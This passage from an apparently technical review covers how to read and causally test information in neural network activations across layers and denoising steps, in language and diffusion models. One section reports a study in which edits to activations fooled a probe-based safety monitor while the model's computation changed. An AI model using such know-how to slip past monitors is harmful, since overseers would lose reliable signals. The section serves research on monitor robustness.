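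Rajaei and colleagues also note that their scores lacked the asymmetry that King and Dehaene associate with a weaker signal. But unequal noise can produce asymmetry in either direction or almost none, so the displaced scores are better evidence of a delay. About a third of the significant points did not fit the displaced pattern, though, and the signal may well have been both weaker and later.

*The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* uses the same test to compare objects on empty and cluttered backgrounds. In 27 people, the best transfer between the two conditions was an average of 56 milliseconds off the diagonal, in the direction expected from a delay.

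### Uneven timing

Delays that vary from run to run are harder to detect because the matrix combines all the runs. *Temporally Unconstrained Decoding Reveals Consistent but Time-Varying Stages of Stimulus Processing* (Vidaurre, Myers and colleagues, 2018) simulated 200 trials in which information about a colour passed through five formats in the same order. The time spent in each format varied, so the trials became more misaligned as they went on.

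Every simulated trial kept switching abruptly from one format to the next, but the resulting matrix was sharp early in the trial and blurred later, as if the code had become more persistent. When the researchers grouped the decoders from different moments by similarity, they also found many more than five groups, because each mixture of formats looked like a new format.

Their remedy is to fit a small number of decoders and estimate when each one applies in each trial. In MEG recordings from ten people who compared the angles of striped patterns, the decoders followed the same order in fast and slow trials. In an example session, they became active about 250 milliseconds earlier when the person responded quickly. The method needs the correct label to time the decoders, even in held-out trials, which inflates its scores, so the researchers subtracted the scores it reached with shuffled labels.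 The estimated timings also predicted people's reaction times, which the method had not used, so they were probably not just due to overfitting.

In AI models, the simplest remedy is to align the runs to an event chosen without using the label, then rebuild the matrix. Researchers can also check individual runs, because an average can hide how the code changed. If half the runs in the earlier example change format at token 200 and half at token 400, a probe for the old format separates the classes half as well on average at token 300. The average would be the same if the direction had turned by 60° in every run. But with abrupt switching, each run's score falls suddenly from full strength to near zero, while with a gradual turn, the scores of all runs decline together. Scores at single tokens are noisy, so researchers may need to average over a few neighbouring tokens to see the difference.

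### Unreliable probe directions

Researchers can also use the cosine between two probes trained at the same step on separate halves of the data to correct for errors in the probes' directions. If that cosine is 0.6, probes from different steps would have a cosine of about 0.6 even if the format had not changed. An observed cosine of 0.5 between steps is then weak evidence of a rotation. If both steps are equally reliable, the corrected cosine is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, which reduces the estimated rotation from 60° to 34°.

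The correction works only if the probes from different steps also come from separate halves, because errors caused by shared examples can raise the cosine. *From Stories to Features* (2026) takes this precaution when comparing the directions of different concepts. Related examples can also inflate the cosine, so *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), which derives sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, keeps each topic within one half.

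Split-half comparisons can still exaggerate reliability if all the examples use the same prompt template. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) derives directions from the contrast between prompts framed as tests and prompts framed as real use. Directions from two halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when both halves used the same pair of templates, but directions from different pairs of templates had a cosine of only 0.37. If the wording around the examples changes between two steps, as it can between conversation turns, the direction may rotate for that reason alone.

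A low cosine between two directions may also make no practical difference. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fitted a direction for people's preferences on each half of a data set. The two directions had a cosine of 0.372, but on held-out pairs from one half, their accuracies were 67.0% and 67.2% and their scores correlated at 0.92. This can happen when two probes differ mainly along directions in which the activations hardly vary, because weights along those directions have little effect on the scores.

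Even a reliable change of direction may be unrelated to the label. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) followed the directions of mathematical concepts through the layers of four models. A concept's directions at neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, but so did directions built from randomly chosen texts. The pattern of similarities among the concepts stayed almost the same from layer to layer, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. This suggests that the whole activation space rotated, including the concept directions.

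### Testing for a rotation

If the whole space has turned, researchers can estimate the rotation without using the label, then check whether it makes the old probe work again. The standard method is called orthogonal Procrustes analysis, and *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses it to match a model's activations across languages, sets out the calculation. Applied to two steps, it works like this:

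1. Record the same examples at steps s and t and subtract each step's average, which gives two tables of numbers, A and B, with one row per example.
2. Find the rotation R that brings AR as close as possible to B. A standard matrix factorisation, AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, gives the answer R = UVᵀ. (It may include a reflection.)
3. Take new examples at step t, subtract that step's average, rotate them back with Rᵀ, and apply the probe from step s.

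If the rotated probe does about as well as one trained at step t, and the unrotated probe does not, the label's encoding has changed in the same way as the rest of the activations. The study of mathematical concepts provides some evidence that such rotations exist between layers. It fitted a rotation on 75% of the concepts and used it to predict the directions of the rest. Across four layers, the predicted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual directions, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 without the rotation. Using the same texts at every layer may have inflated the fit.

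The map can create the match it is supposed to detect. A rotation of a 4,000-dimensional space has about 8 million adjustable numbers, while 1,000 examples supply only 4 million measurements per step. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares different models, reports that similarity after a fitted rotation was 0.77 for real data and still 0.40 for shuffled data. Researchers should therefore test the map on new examples and also fit a second map after randomly re-pairing the activations at step s with those at step t.

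More flexible maps carry a greater risk because they can stretch the space as well as rotate it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matched sentences between models trained on different languages. A rotation matched 88.7% of them correctly, compared with 0.2% without a map. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks had lower average error than the rotation but matched fewer sentences correctly.

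The examples used to fit the rotation also matter. If half are harmful requests, harmfulness may be one of the largest differences in the data, and the rotation will align it even without labels. Neutral text reduces this risk. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used 600 unlabelled examples from a reading-comprehension data set to transfer probes from one language model to another. According to its subtitle, better alignment does not mean better probe transfer, so the probe itself still has to pass the test.

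Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, studied networks performing a memory task. The networks saw a series of objects and judged whether each one matched the object one, two or three places earlier in location, identity or category. Decoders trained on activity from the time step when an object appeared worked poorly at later steps, although their accuracy recovered somewhat when the network had to use the memory. After Lei and colleagues rotated these decoders using Procrustes analysis, they were almost as accurate as decoders trained at the later steps.

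That result is weaker than it looks because the researchers trained decoders with labels at both steps, then fitted the rotation to the decoders' weights. A rotation can turn any direction into any other, so for a yes-or-no label, which needs only one direction, this procedure would succeed whatever the model did. The researchers used a few decoders per property, such as one for each of four locations, and a rotation can match them all whenever the angles between them are similar at both steps.

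Lei and colleagues then ran a stricter test, applying each rotation to cases they had not fitted it to. A rotation fitted for one object in the series also worked for another that had been in memory equally long, but a rotation fitted for one time step did not work for the next. The networks thus seem to have recoded every object through the same sequence of rotations, with a different rotation at each step. The study tested only small recurrent networks on this type of task, and a transformer may behave differently.

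### From pattern to verdict

The table assumes held-out examples throughout. "Fresh probe" means one trained at the test step.

| Pattern | Most likely verdict |
|---|---|
| The old probe's accuracy falls to about 50%, but its AUROC stays high | Same format, shifted average |
| The old probe scores lower than at its own step, but about as well as a fresh probe | Same format, weaker signal |
| Both the old probe and a fresh probe fail | Transient, or too weak to detect with the available data |
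| Across two conditions, the old probe works best at a later or earlier step | Same format, different timing |
| The average matrix is blurred, but single runs switch abruptly at different steps | Format changes, with uneven timing |
| The cosine between steps is low, but so is the cosine between split halves | No verdict until more data make the directions reliable |
| The directions differ reliably, but the old probe does as well as a fresh one | Stable for practical purposes, though the direction may have turned |
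| A fresh probe works and the old one fails, but a rotation fitted without labels restores it | Transformed along with the rest of the activations |
| A fresh probe works and the old one fails, even after the rotation | Transformed in a way that the rotation does not capture |
| A fresh probe works and the old one has an AUROC reliably below 0.5 | Transformed, with the direction partly or fully reversed |

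## Testing whether the model uses the information at that step

A probe can read information that has no effect on the model's output. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) fitted probes for calendar dates to the language model Pythia 1.4B at eight points in its training. Before training, when the weights were random, a probe already explained 95.6% of the variation in the date, presumably because different dates contain different words, and even random weights turn different words into different activations. An untrained model can't calculate with dates, so it wasn't using this information. A trained model's activations can also contain information the model doesn't use, such as a detail of the prompt that the task doesn't need, or something left over from a finished calculation.

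To find out whether a model uses some information at a given step, researchers change the information at that step and check whether the output changes. The range of steps at which the change affects the output is the causal window. Suppose a probe can read whether a request is harmful at layers 8 to 32, but changing that information alters the model's refusals only at layers 8 to 18. Those layers are the causal window. By layer 19, the model has either finished using the information or copied it somewhere the researchers did not change, such as another token's vector.

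### Adding, removing and swapping

There are three main ways to change an activation h, listed here from weakest to strongest evidence about the model's normal behaviour.

- **Adding a direction** gives h + αv, where v might point from harmless to harmful activations and α sets the size of the push. If the model then refuses harmless requests, its later layers can respond to this direction. They may not do so normally, because the push can be larger than anything that occurs in a real run.
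- **Removing a direction** gives h − (u·h − m)u, where u has length one and m is the average of u·h over many prompts. Every prompt then has the same value along u. If the model stops refusing harmful requests, it needed something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model may still have a second copy elsewhere.
- **Swapping** replaces h with h′, the activation from another run at the same step. Replacing all of it changes everything that differs between the two runs, so a more specific version swaps only the part along u, giving h + (u·h′ − u·h)u. The new value comes from a real run, and researchers can predict the result, because the output should move towards that of the other run.

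To measure a causal window, researchers make the change at one step, let the rest of the run continue normally, and repeat the test for each step. In a transformer, information removed from a vector at layer 5 stays absent unless a later layer writes it back. An effect at layer 5 therefore shows that the model needs the information at layer 5 or later, but not necessarily at layer 5 itself. In a diffusion model, a changed activation directly affects only that step's noise estimate, and the next step recomputes its activations from a slightly different image. The effect of changing one step may be too small to detect, so researchers may have to change several neighbouring steps together. Researchers have causally localised negative and positive valence in the layers of language models, but the effect of steering can change during a dialogue, so a window measured at one turn may not hold at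 another.

Any large enough change to an activation will change the output, so each intervention needs a control with random directions. The control should change the same number of dimensions and move the activation equally far. If removing the harm direction lowers the refusal rate by 40 percentage points and the control lowers it by one to three, the effect depends on which direction is removed.

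A stricter control is made from the same kind of activation. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for the answer alone. They then replaced the last activation of the answer-only prompt with the late-layer activation from each reasoning token in turn. On average, 17% of the swaps produced the right answer.

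For each question, the researchers averaged the activations that had succeeded and, separately, those that had failed. They then rotated the answer-only activation to point along one average or the other, without changing its length. Accuracy rose from 46% to 80% with the successful average and fell to 9% with the failed one. Both averages came from the same reasoning and the same layer, so inserting activations from a reasoning run can't by itself explain the difference. However, they had chosen the successful activations by checking them against the correct answers, and some may just contain the answer. The experiment shows that the answer-only run can use this information, but the model may not use it at that point in its own reasoning.

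When the researchers repeated the rotation towards the successful average at every generated token, accuracy fell to 6%. An intervention applied throughout a run can therefore fail by ruining the output, even if the same change works well when applied once.

The choice of direction is another source of error, because a probe's weights often don't point along the difference between the two classes. Suppose one entry of an activation contains a signal plus noise, s + n, and another contains only the noise, n. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), even though only the first entry contains the signal. Removing the probe's direction leaves both entries at n + s/2, so a later layer that reads the first entry still receives half the signal. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to tell successful activations from failed ones and found a median cosine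 of 0.30 between the probes' weights and the direction along which the two groups differed. The difference between the class averages is usually a better choice for an intervention.

### A date that the model does not seem to use

Fadnavis and colleagues asked language models questions such as how many days lie between March 15 and June 22. Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42% correctly. A linear probe at layer 1 explained 98% of the variation in the date's position on a yearly circle, where December 31 is next to January 1. Removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of removing random directions.

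They then used distributed alignment search to look for directions in the same layer that did matter. This method usually finds directions by swapping them between runs, but here it looked for the four directions whose removal did the most damage to the model's answers. Removing them cut accuracy to 0%, including on questions the search had not used. Three other models gave similar results.

| Model | Accuracy when intact | Four searched directions removed | Four random directions removed |
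|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

Fadnavis and colleagues compared the probe's directions with the searched ones by measuring what they call the readout–mediator angle. This is the average of four angles between the two four-dimensional subspaces that the directions span. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The second is the angle between the closest pair at right angles to the first pair, and so on. The average is 0° if the subspaces are identical and 90° if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other.

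For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average angle is about

arccos √(k/d)

Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so for k = 4 the square root is 1/24 and the chance level is 87.6°. The measured angle was 87.9°, so the probe's directions were no closer to the searched ones than random directions would be.

A near-chance angle between a direction and the searched subspace is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that direction. The four directions along which the activations varied most were at 86.7° to the subspace, also close to chance, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. The removal tests are more informative, but removing the probe's directions barely changed the activation, because they accounted for only 3% of its length, less than the 4% for random directions. Two methods designed to erase linearly readable information, INLP and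 LEACE, also did not lower accuracy, which makes it more likely that the model did not use the readable date at this layer.

The searched directions probably carried more than date information. They accounted for 19% of the activation's length, and the random controls had the same number of directions but did not match that share. The researchers also set the searched directions to zero rather than to their average, which may have removed something common to all the prompts. After the removal, the model no longer produced whole numbers as answers, and the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability fell by 69. If the model had lost only the date information and spread its probability evenly over 365 durations, the drop would have been at most ln 365, or about 5.9. Interpretable features that aligned with the searched directions at layer 1 responded to the word "is", which ends the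 question prompt, and not to dates or durations.

Still, removing the directions did not break the model in general. Accuracy stayed at 100% on 160 arithmetic and counting questions, but fell by 10 points on questions about taking items away. On date questions with a different wording, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%. The directions clearly matter for these questions, but they may partly track the form of the sentence.

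The study also shows how hard it is to tell when a model uses information. An estimate of how strongly each layer's attention affected the answer peaked at 1.90 in layer 24 and was only 0.14 in layer 1, where the date was easiest to read. Removing directions at layer 1 still had a large effect because every later layer builds on its output. When the researchers removed a group of attention heads that linked dates one or two months apart, the heads in layers 11 and 12 mattered most, and those in layers 23 to 25 hardly mattered. The estimate and the direct removals therefore point to different layers.

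Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that a safety monitor based on a probe could miss a change in the model's computation. They edited the activations along the searched directions to match a different date, and adjusted the probe's directions to hide the edit. The error in the searched directions reached 71 days, while the probe was off by only 5.7 days. This shows that someone who can edit activations can fool a probe, but it gives little indication of how often a model would do so unaided.

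The same pattern appeared in single-digit addition (25 questions) and in movement along a number line (60 questions). None of these labels is evaluative, and the largest model had about 9 billion parameters. A probe that reliably predicts harmful output is also useful as a monitor even if it reads a by-product instead of the directions that the model uses. But the by-product may stop predicting the output in new situations, for instance after more training. The date result is a reason to test monitors for this problem, but not evidence that they generally fail.

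### Changing the prompt during image generation

In a diffusion model, researchers can intervene without editing activations at all, by changing the prompt partway through a run. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, begin with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person". At timestep t they switch to a prompt with one added concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". When the image is finished, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, judges whether the person is old. Concept insertion success is the probability that the concept appears:

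CIS(t) = images that show the concept after a switch at t / all images with a switch at t

They estimated it from 100 random starting noises for each concept and base prompt. Some noises produce an old person even without the switch, so they discarded those. If too few noises were left, they also steered the base run away from the concept.

The study covered five image generators (Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev) and about 800 concept descriptions, including weather, style, age, clothing and animals. Time runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. Success falls as the switch comes later, and the researchers record the times at which it reaches 70% and 50%. For accessories worn by a person, the average times were:

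| Model | 70% success | 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, which takes 50 steps, a switch after step 21 worked about 70% of the time and a switch after step 27 worked about half the time. Style, weather, season and time of day became fixed earliest, followed by age and gender, while accessories were among the last things that could still be added. The timing also depended on the setting. A horse had to be added to a living room earlier than a cat did, and Sammani and colleagues found the same for other unusual combinations.

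Concepts became fixed earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which belong to a newer family called rectified-flow models. But "earlier" here refers to timesteps, not noise levels, so some of the difference may disappear if researchers compare the models at equal noise.

The researchers tested "elegant", the most evaluative concept in the study, along with "creative" and "art" on a single base prompt. Success for "creative" and "art" started at around 0.8 but fell below 0.5 much earlier in the run than success for "elegant". Three of the four vision-language models used as judges produced closely matching curves, while the smallest produced lower scores. The curves depend on how the judge models classify elegance, and human viewers may disagree.

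Insertion success measures how late a new prompt can still change the result, without using a probe. The point at which a concept can no longer be inserted can therefore differ from its onset, the first step at which a probe can read it. Suppose a probe can tell at step 10 whether the person in the image will be old or young, but a new prompt can still change the person's age until step 25. For those 15 steps, the age is readable but not yet fixed. The reverse is also possible, if the noise determines some feature of the image before any linear probe can detect it.

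A late switch also leaves fewer steps for the new prompt. Suppose a concept appears whenever the model receives the new prompt for any 20 of 50 steps. Switching after step 30 works but switching after step 31 fails, so step 30 looks decisive even though all 50 steps matter equally. Researchers can find the influence of particular steps by using the new prompt for a short stretch and then returning to the old one.

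Sammani and colleagues also tried the opposite change, starting with the concept in the prompt and dropping it later. Removing a concept tended to stop working considerably earlier in the run than inserting one. By then, the early steps had already pushed the image towards the concept. The causal window for a concept therefore depends on whether researchers add or remove it.

### Interventions that create unusual states

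An intervention can also change the output by putting the model into a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves, for a simple case, that this is bound to happen if researchers swap individual entries between activations often enough. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie on a circle of radius 1, including (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Replacing the second entry of the first activation with that of the second gives (0.8, 0.8), which is off the circle, at a distance of 1.13 from the centre. The later layers did not learn to handle such activations, so their response may not reflect how the model normally works.

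An intervention can produce the output researchers expected by activating a dormant pathway, which has no effect on natural inputs but responds to the altered activation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts a dispute over such pathways. One group showed that they can make a subspace swap succeed, and another questioned how common this is in practice. To test methods for detecting misleading interventions, the paper adds pathways that have no effect on its benchmark prompts to a pretrained model, so researchers know which interventions the methods should detect.

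One way to detect unusual states is to compare the altered activation with natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score how good an answer is), uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where a is the altered activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of activations from normal runs. The library flags an activation if D exceeds 2, and treats the flag as serious if the intervention's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores. A fixed cut-off of 2 suits a single number better than a long vector. With 2,000 Gaussian entries, a perfectly normal activation has a distance of about √2000, or 45. Researchers should therefore set the cut-off using natural activations that they did not use to estimate μ and Σ. A flagged effect may still be genuine, but they should check it with a smaller change or a value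 from a real run.

The date study may be a case of this kind. Removing any one of the four searched directions lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.08 to 0.51, while removing all four lowered it by 69, which is 59 times the sum of the separate effects. Fadnavis and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions work together, but pushing the model into an unusual state could cause the same sudden drop. Swapping the values along the four directions between two date questions would help distinguish these explanations, because if the model uses the directions together, its answer should change to a specific number of days.

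### Combining the probe and the intervention

| | Changing the information alters the output | Changing it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | The model probably uses the information at this step or later | The information may be idle, or the model may use another copy or other directions |
| **Not readable** | The model may encode it in a form the probe can't read, or the intervention may have supplied it | There is no sign of the information at this step, provided that both tests could have detected it |

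We can conclude that the information is readable and affects the output only if changes of the same size in random directions have little effect and the altered activations resemble natural ones. Swapping activations gives the best evidence, especially if the output changes by the predicted amount.

When a probe can read the information but trying to remove it doesn't change the output, researchers should first train a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still works, the intervention did not remove the information. If the new probe fails, they can repeat the removal at every token position, in case the model is using a copy from another token. They can reasonably call the information unused at that step only if the output still doesn't change.

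An intervention can change the output at a step where a probe can't yet read the information, because the intervention adds that information. For example, adding a harm direction at layer 3 might make a model refuse, even though it normally doesn't compute whether a request is harmful until layer 8. The same happens in image generation, where a new prompt is most effective near the start of the run, before the picture shows any trace of the concept. Removing or swapping the model's own activations is a better test. If that also changes the output, the information may already be present in a nonlinear form, and a stronger probe may be able to find it.

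## Denoising steps in image, video and text diffusion models

People who use image generators often make several pictures from one prompt and keep the best. Each picture takes dozens of denoising steps, so abandoning the poor ones early would save most of the computation. Several research groups have therefore trained predictors of final quality on the model's internal features partway through generating an image or video. Their results show how early quality can be predicted, but provide less evidence about how the model represents it. The predictions may also depend partly on the prompt rather than the picture.

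### Forecasting the quality of an image

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests a method called Probe-Select on four image generators. For each of 100,000 captions, the researchers generated five images from different starting noises, then scored every finished image with eight automatic evaluators. These include ImageReward, which was trained on human comparisons to predict how much people like an image for a given prompt, and AestheticScore, which rates attractiveness without using the prompt. For each evaluator, they trained a small neural network to predict the final score from the activations of one block of the denoiser.

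They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large:

| Share of the run completed | ImageReward | AestheticScore |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.99 | 0.71 |

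Nearly all of the improvement came in the first fifth of the run. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which turns the model's current estimate of the clean image into a picture and scores this preview with an ordinary evaluator. At 20% of the run, the preview scores had a correlation of about 0.52 with the final score from BLIP-ITM, which measures how well an image matches its text, compared with 0.98 for Probe-Select. The previews are a weak baseline, though, because they are blurry and ordinary evaluators are trained on finished pictures.

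The predictor in *Diffusion Probe* instead uses cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. For FLUX at a resolution of 1024 × 1024, the rank correlation was 0.69 at step 3, 0.75 at step 4, 0.77 at step 6 and 0.74 at step 7. The AUROC for separating above-median from below-median images rose from 0.83 at step 3 to 0.90 at step 6. These figures are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary batch of images, because the researchers chose test images with a wide spread of scores, which makes them easier to rank.

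Both methods save time in the same way. They run every candidate for a few steps, keep those with the best forecasts and finish only these. If there are N candidates, K of them continue, and the choice comes after a share η of the run, then the cost compared with finishing them all is

cost = η + (1 − η) × K/N

If one of five candidates is kept after 20% of the denoising steps, the process takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.36 of the computation needed to finish all five, a reduction of 64%. That is still 1.8 times the computation needed to generate a single picture. *Diffusion Probe* reports that choosing among ten candidates took 42.6 seconds instead of 147, while generating one picture took 14.7 seconds.

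### What the prompt contributes

Some prompts reliably produce better pictures than others. If 60% of the variation in final scores lies between prompts and 40% between pictures made from the same prompt, a predictor that uses only each prompt's average score has a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77, with the actual scores. That is as high as *Diffusion Probe*'s best result at the four steps above, but this predictor couldn't help choose among pictures made from the same prompt. Bulut found the same problem with question difficulty in mathematics.

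The prompt contains evaluative information before any denoising begins. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 1,000 one-word prompts, such as "bear". People had rated each object from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, including whether it is dangerous or can cause pain and whether they love it. The researchers trained linear regressions to predict these ratings from the vectors that the text encoder, CLIP, produces from the prompt, and from two places in the denoiser at each of 50 steps. They tested each regression on objects left out of its training data.

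The average error was lowest at the text encoder's final layer and significantly higher at every denoising step. The error at the denoiser's output rose over the early steps and then levelled off. The error at its bottleneck, the narrow middle of the network, stayed nearly constant. However, the denoiser receives the text encoder's vectors again at every step, just before the bottleneck, so the same information could be readable there each time even if the denoiser kept none of it. The constant error therefore does not show that the image carried the attributes from step to step.

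The denoiser's higher error may be partly due to the number of summary dimensions in its regressions. The regressions on CLIP worked best with about 120, while Braunstein and colleagues searched between 1,550 and 1,950 for the denoiser's output, and more dimensions are harder to fit with 1,000 objects. The attributes also became harder to tell apart, as the share of attribute pairs that were unrelated in the human ratings but related in the probes' weights rose from 3.7% at the text encoder to 20.2% at the denoiser's output. A probe for danger trained on the denoiser's output is therefore more likely to also respond to another attribute.

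The ratings apply to the word rather than to each picture, so all 50 pictures the researchers generated of a bear have the same label. The study can therefore show that information about the prompt is readable, but not whether one picture of a bear will turn out better than another.

Probe-Select also seems to rely on the prompt. For evaluators that use the prompt, its predictor receives the prompt's embedding along with the activations, and its training includes a term that ties its internal features to the prompt. When the researchers removed that term for ImageReward on FLUX, the rank correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.66. Predictors trained on one generator also worked on the other three, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. This is surprising, since there is no reason to expect two generators to encode quality along the same directions. The transfer may come from similar picture layouts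 or from the prompt, which is the same for every generator. A predictor given only the prompt would help separate these explanations, but *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* does not include one.

Its selection test is better evidence. The chosen pictures were better than average. With Stable Diffusion 2, the mean ImageReward score was 0.49 for all candidates and 1.59 for the chosen ones. A predictor that used only the prompt would give all five candidates the same score and could do no better than a random choice, so the activations at 20% must contain information about the individual run.

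How much they contain is less certain. On FLUX, choosing the best of five pictures raised the score from 0.92 to 1.79. In a separate test with 1,000 captions, where the average was about 0.95, choosing the best of ten raised it only to 1.36, and the best of a hundred to 1.45. Choosing from more candidates should give a higher score, so the two results are inconsistent, and the gain from five candidates may be overstated.

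### Human preferences at different noise levels

Comparing outputs from the same prompt rules out the prompt as an explanation for their differences. *Through the PRISM* (Wu, Po and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to study video. Three annotators compared the two videos in each pair for visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. The researchers dropped a pair if any two of these judgements favoured different videos, which left 26,391 pairs for training. The remaining pairs are therefore easier than ordinary comparisons.

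They then mixed noise into the finished videos, passed them through the first 12 blocks of a frozen video generator, and trained a small network to give the preferred video a higher score. The results here show how often the version based on the generator Wan2.1-14B picked the preferred video on VideoGen-RewardBench, a separate set of human comparisons. Ties are left out, so guessing gives about 50%. UnifiedReward is an 8-billion-parameter evaluator that scores visible frames.

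| Timestep (higher means more noise) | PRISM | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|
| 989 | 60.4% | 49.9% |
| 949 | 69.9% | 50.3% |
| 899 | 72.6% | 50.2% |
| 499 | 75.8% | 53.0% |
| 99 | 76.8% | 75.8% |
| 0 (clean) | 74.1% | 77.4% |

Information about human preference can thus be read through heavy noise. However, the comparison puts UnifiedReward at a disadvantage because it had to judge noisy frames directly. Estimating the clean video first would have helped it, but would have required another pass through the generator.

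As these are noised copies of finished videos, the table can't show when a forecast becomes possible in a real run. For that, Wu and colleagues generated five candidates per prompt, let PRISM choose one partway through, and scored the result with VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality. These are the totals for the generator CogVideoX-2B, which takes 50 steps:

| How the video was chosen | VBench total |
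|---|---|
| No choice | 80.27 |
| At random from five | 80.55 |
| PRISM at step 1 | 80.52 |
| PRISM at step 5 | 80.85 |
| PRISM at step 10 | 81.16 |
| PRISM at step 50 | 80.79 |
| VideoReward, on finished videos | 81.09 |

A random choice can't improve quality on average, so its apparent gain of 0.28 points shows how much the benchmark varies by chance. PRISM did no better than the random choice at step 1. At step 10 it was 0.6 points above the random choice and level with VideoReward, the best evaluator of finished videos in this test. On a second generator, Wan2.1-1.3B, a reader of the same size gained 0.2 to 0.5 points over random choice. Some usable information is probably present by step 5 or 10, but the improvement in quality is small and much less clear than the saving in time. Choosing at step 1 took 10% of the time that the slowest evaluator needed on CogVideoX-2B and 19% on Wan2.1-1.3B.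 Choosing slightly later matched or beat the best evaluator in a quarter to a third of its time.

For images, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* finds that human preferences are easiest to read at intermediate noise. Accuracy was highest at noise levels between about 0.3 and 0.7 (where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise), and lower both for clean images and at 0.8. PRISM's accuracy also dipped slightly on clean videos. Generators are trained to remove noise, so their training includes few clean inputs, which may explain why their features are less informative for such inputs. A drop in a probe's score at the last few steps therefore need not mean that the model has discarded the information.

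### One predictor at several steps

Three of these studies come close to testing a predictor at steps it was not trained on.

*Diffusion Probe* applied a predictor trained on FLUX, unchanged, at several points of a 25-step run at a higher resolution. The rank correlation was 0.79 at step 5, 0.76 at step 21, 0.75 at step 22 and 0.74 at step 24. These results resemble a nearly flat row of a temporal generalization matrix, which is what a stable format would produce.

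The row shows one predictor's results at every step, without comparing them to those of predictors trained at each step. At step 24 of 25 the picture is almost finished, and the evaluator's score depends only on the picture and the prompt. A predictor trained at that step might reach 0.95, in which case the original predictor would be missing much of the information available by then. Its results could also be similar across steps because it picks up on the prompt, which affects the attention maps at every step and varied across the test pictures.

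PRISM uses a single scoring network for all noise levels, trained on videos at randomly chosen levels. Its success shows that one readout can work from heavy noise to a clean video. This doesn't establish that value-relevant information keeps the same format across noise levels, because the researchers held out no noise levels for testing.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* comes closest to testing transfer. The researchers trained some versions of their image scorer at a single noise level and one at all levels, without changing the rest of the method. They tested the scorers on several sets of human preferences, including HPDv3, which came from the same source as the training data, and HPDv2, which did not.

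| Noise level in training | Accuracy on HPDv3 | Accuracy on HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 74.4% | 59.2% |
| 0.2 | 74.7% | 62.9% |
| 0.7 | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| All levels | 75.1% | 78.7% |

The study tested at a noise level of 0.4 by default. If it did so here, the first three rows are transfer scores, and on familiar kinds of images they are almost as good as the score of the version trained at all levels. That would suggest that the features that predict preference change little between noise levels of 0 and 0.7. On unfamiliar images the versions differ widely, perhaps because training with more noise stops the scorer from relying on fine details peculiar to one data set. The comparison is also limited because the researchers adjusted the generator's weights while training each scorer, so the versions did not read exactly the same activations.

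### Why the order of appearance differs between models

*Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order in which a diffusion model settles an image's broad structure and detail depends on how the model represents images numerically. Diffusion models are usually thought to settle structure first. Because the order can vary, researchers can't always predict when a label becomes readable from whether it depends on composition or texture.

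Their method needs no probe. It measures how much a feature of the image helps a network to remove noise:

1. Take images with a known feature, such as the class "dog", and add noise until the signal-to-noise ratio is γ.
2. Train a network to recover the clean images, and record its average squared error.
3. Train another network that is also told the feature, and record its error.
4. Subtract the second error from the first and halve the result.

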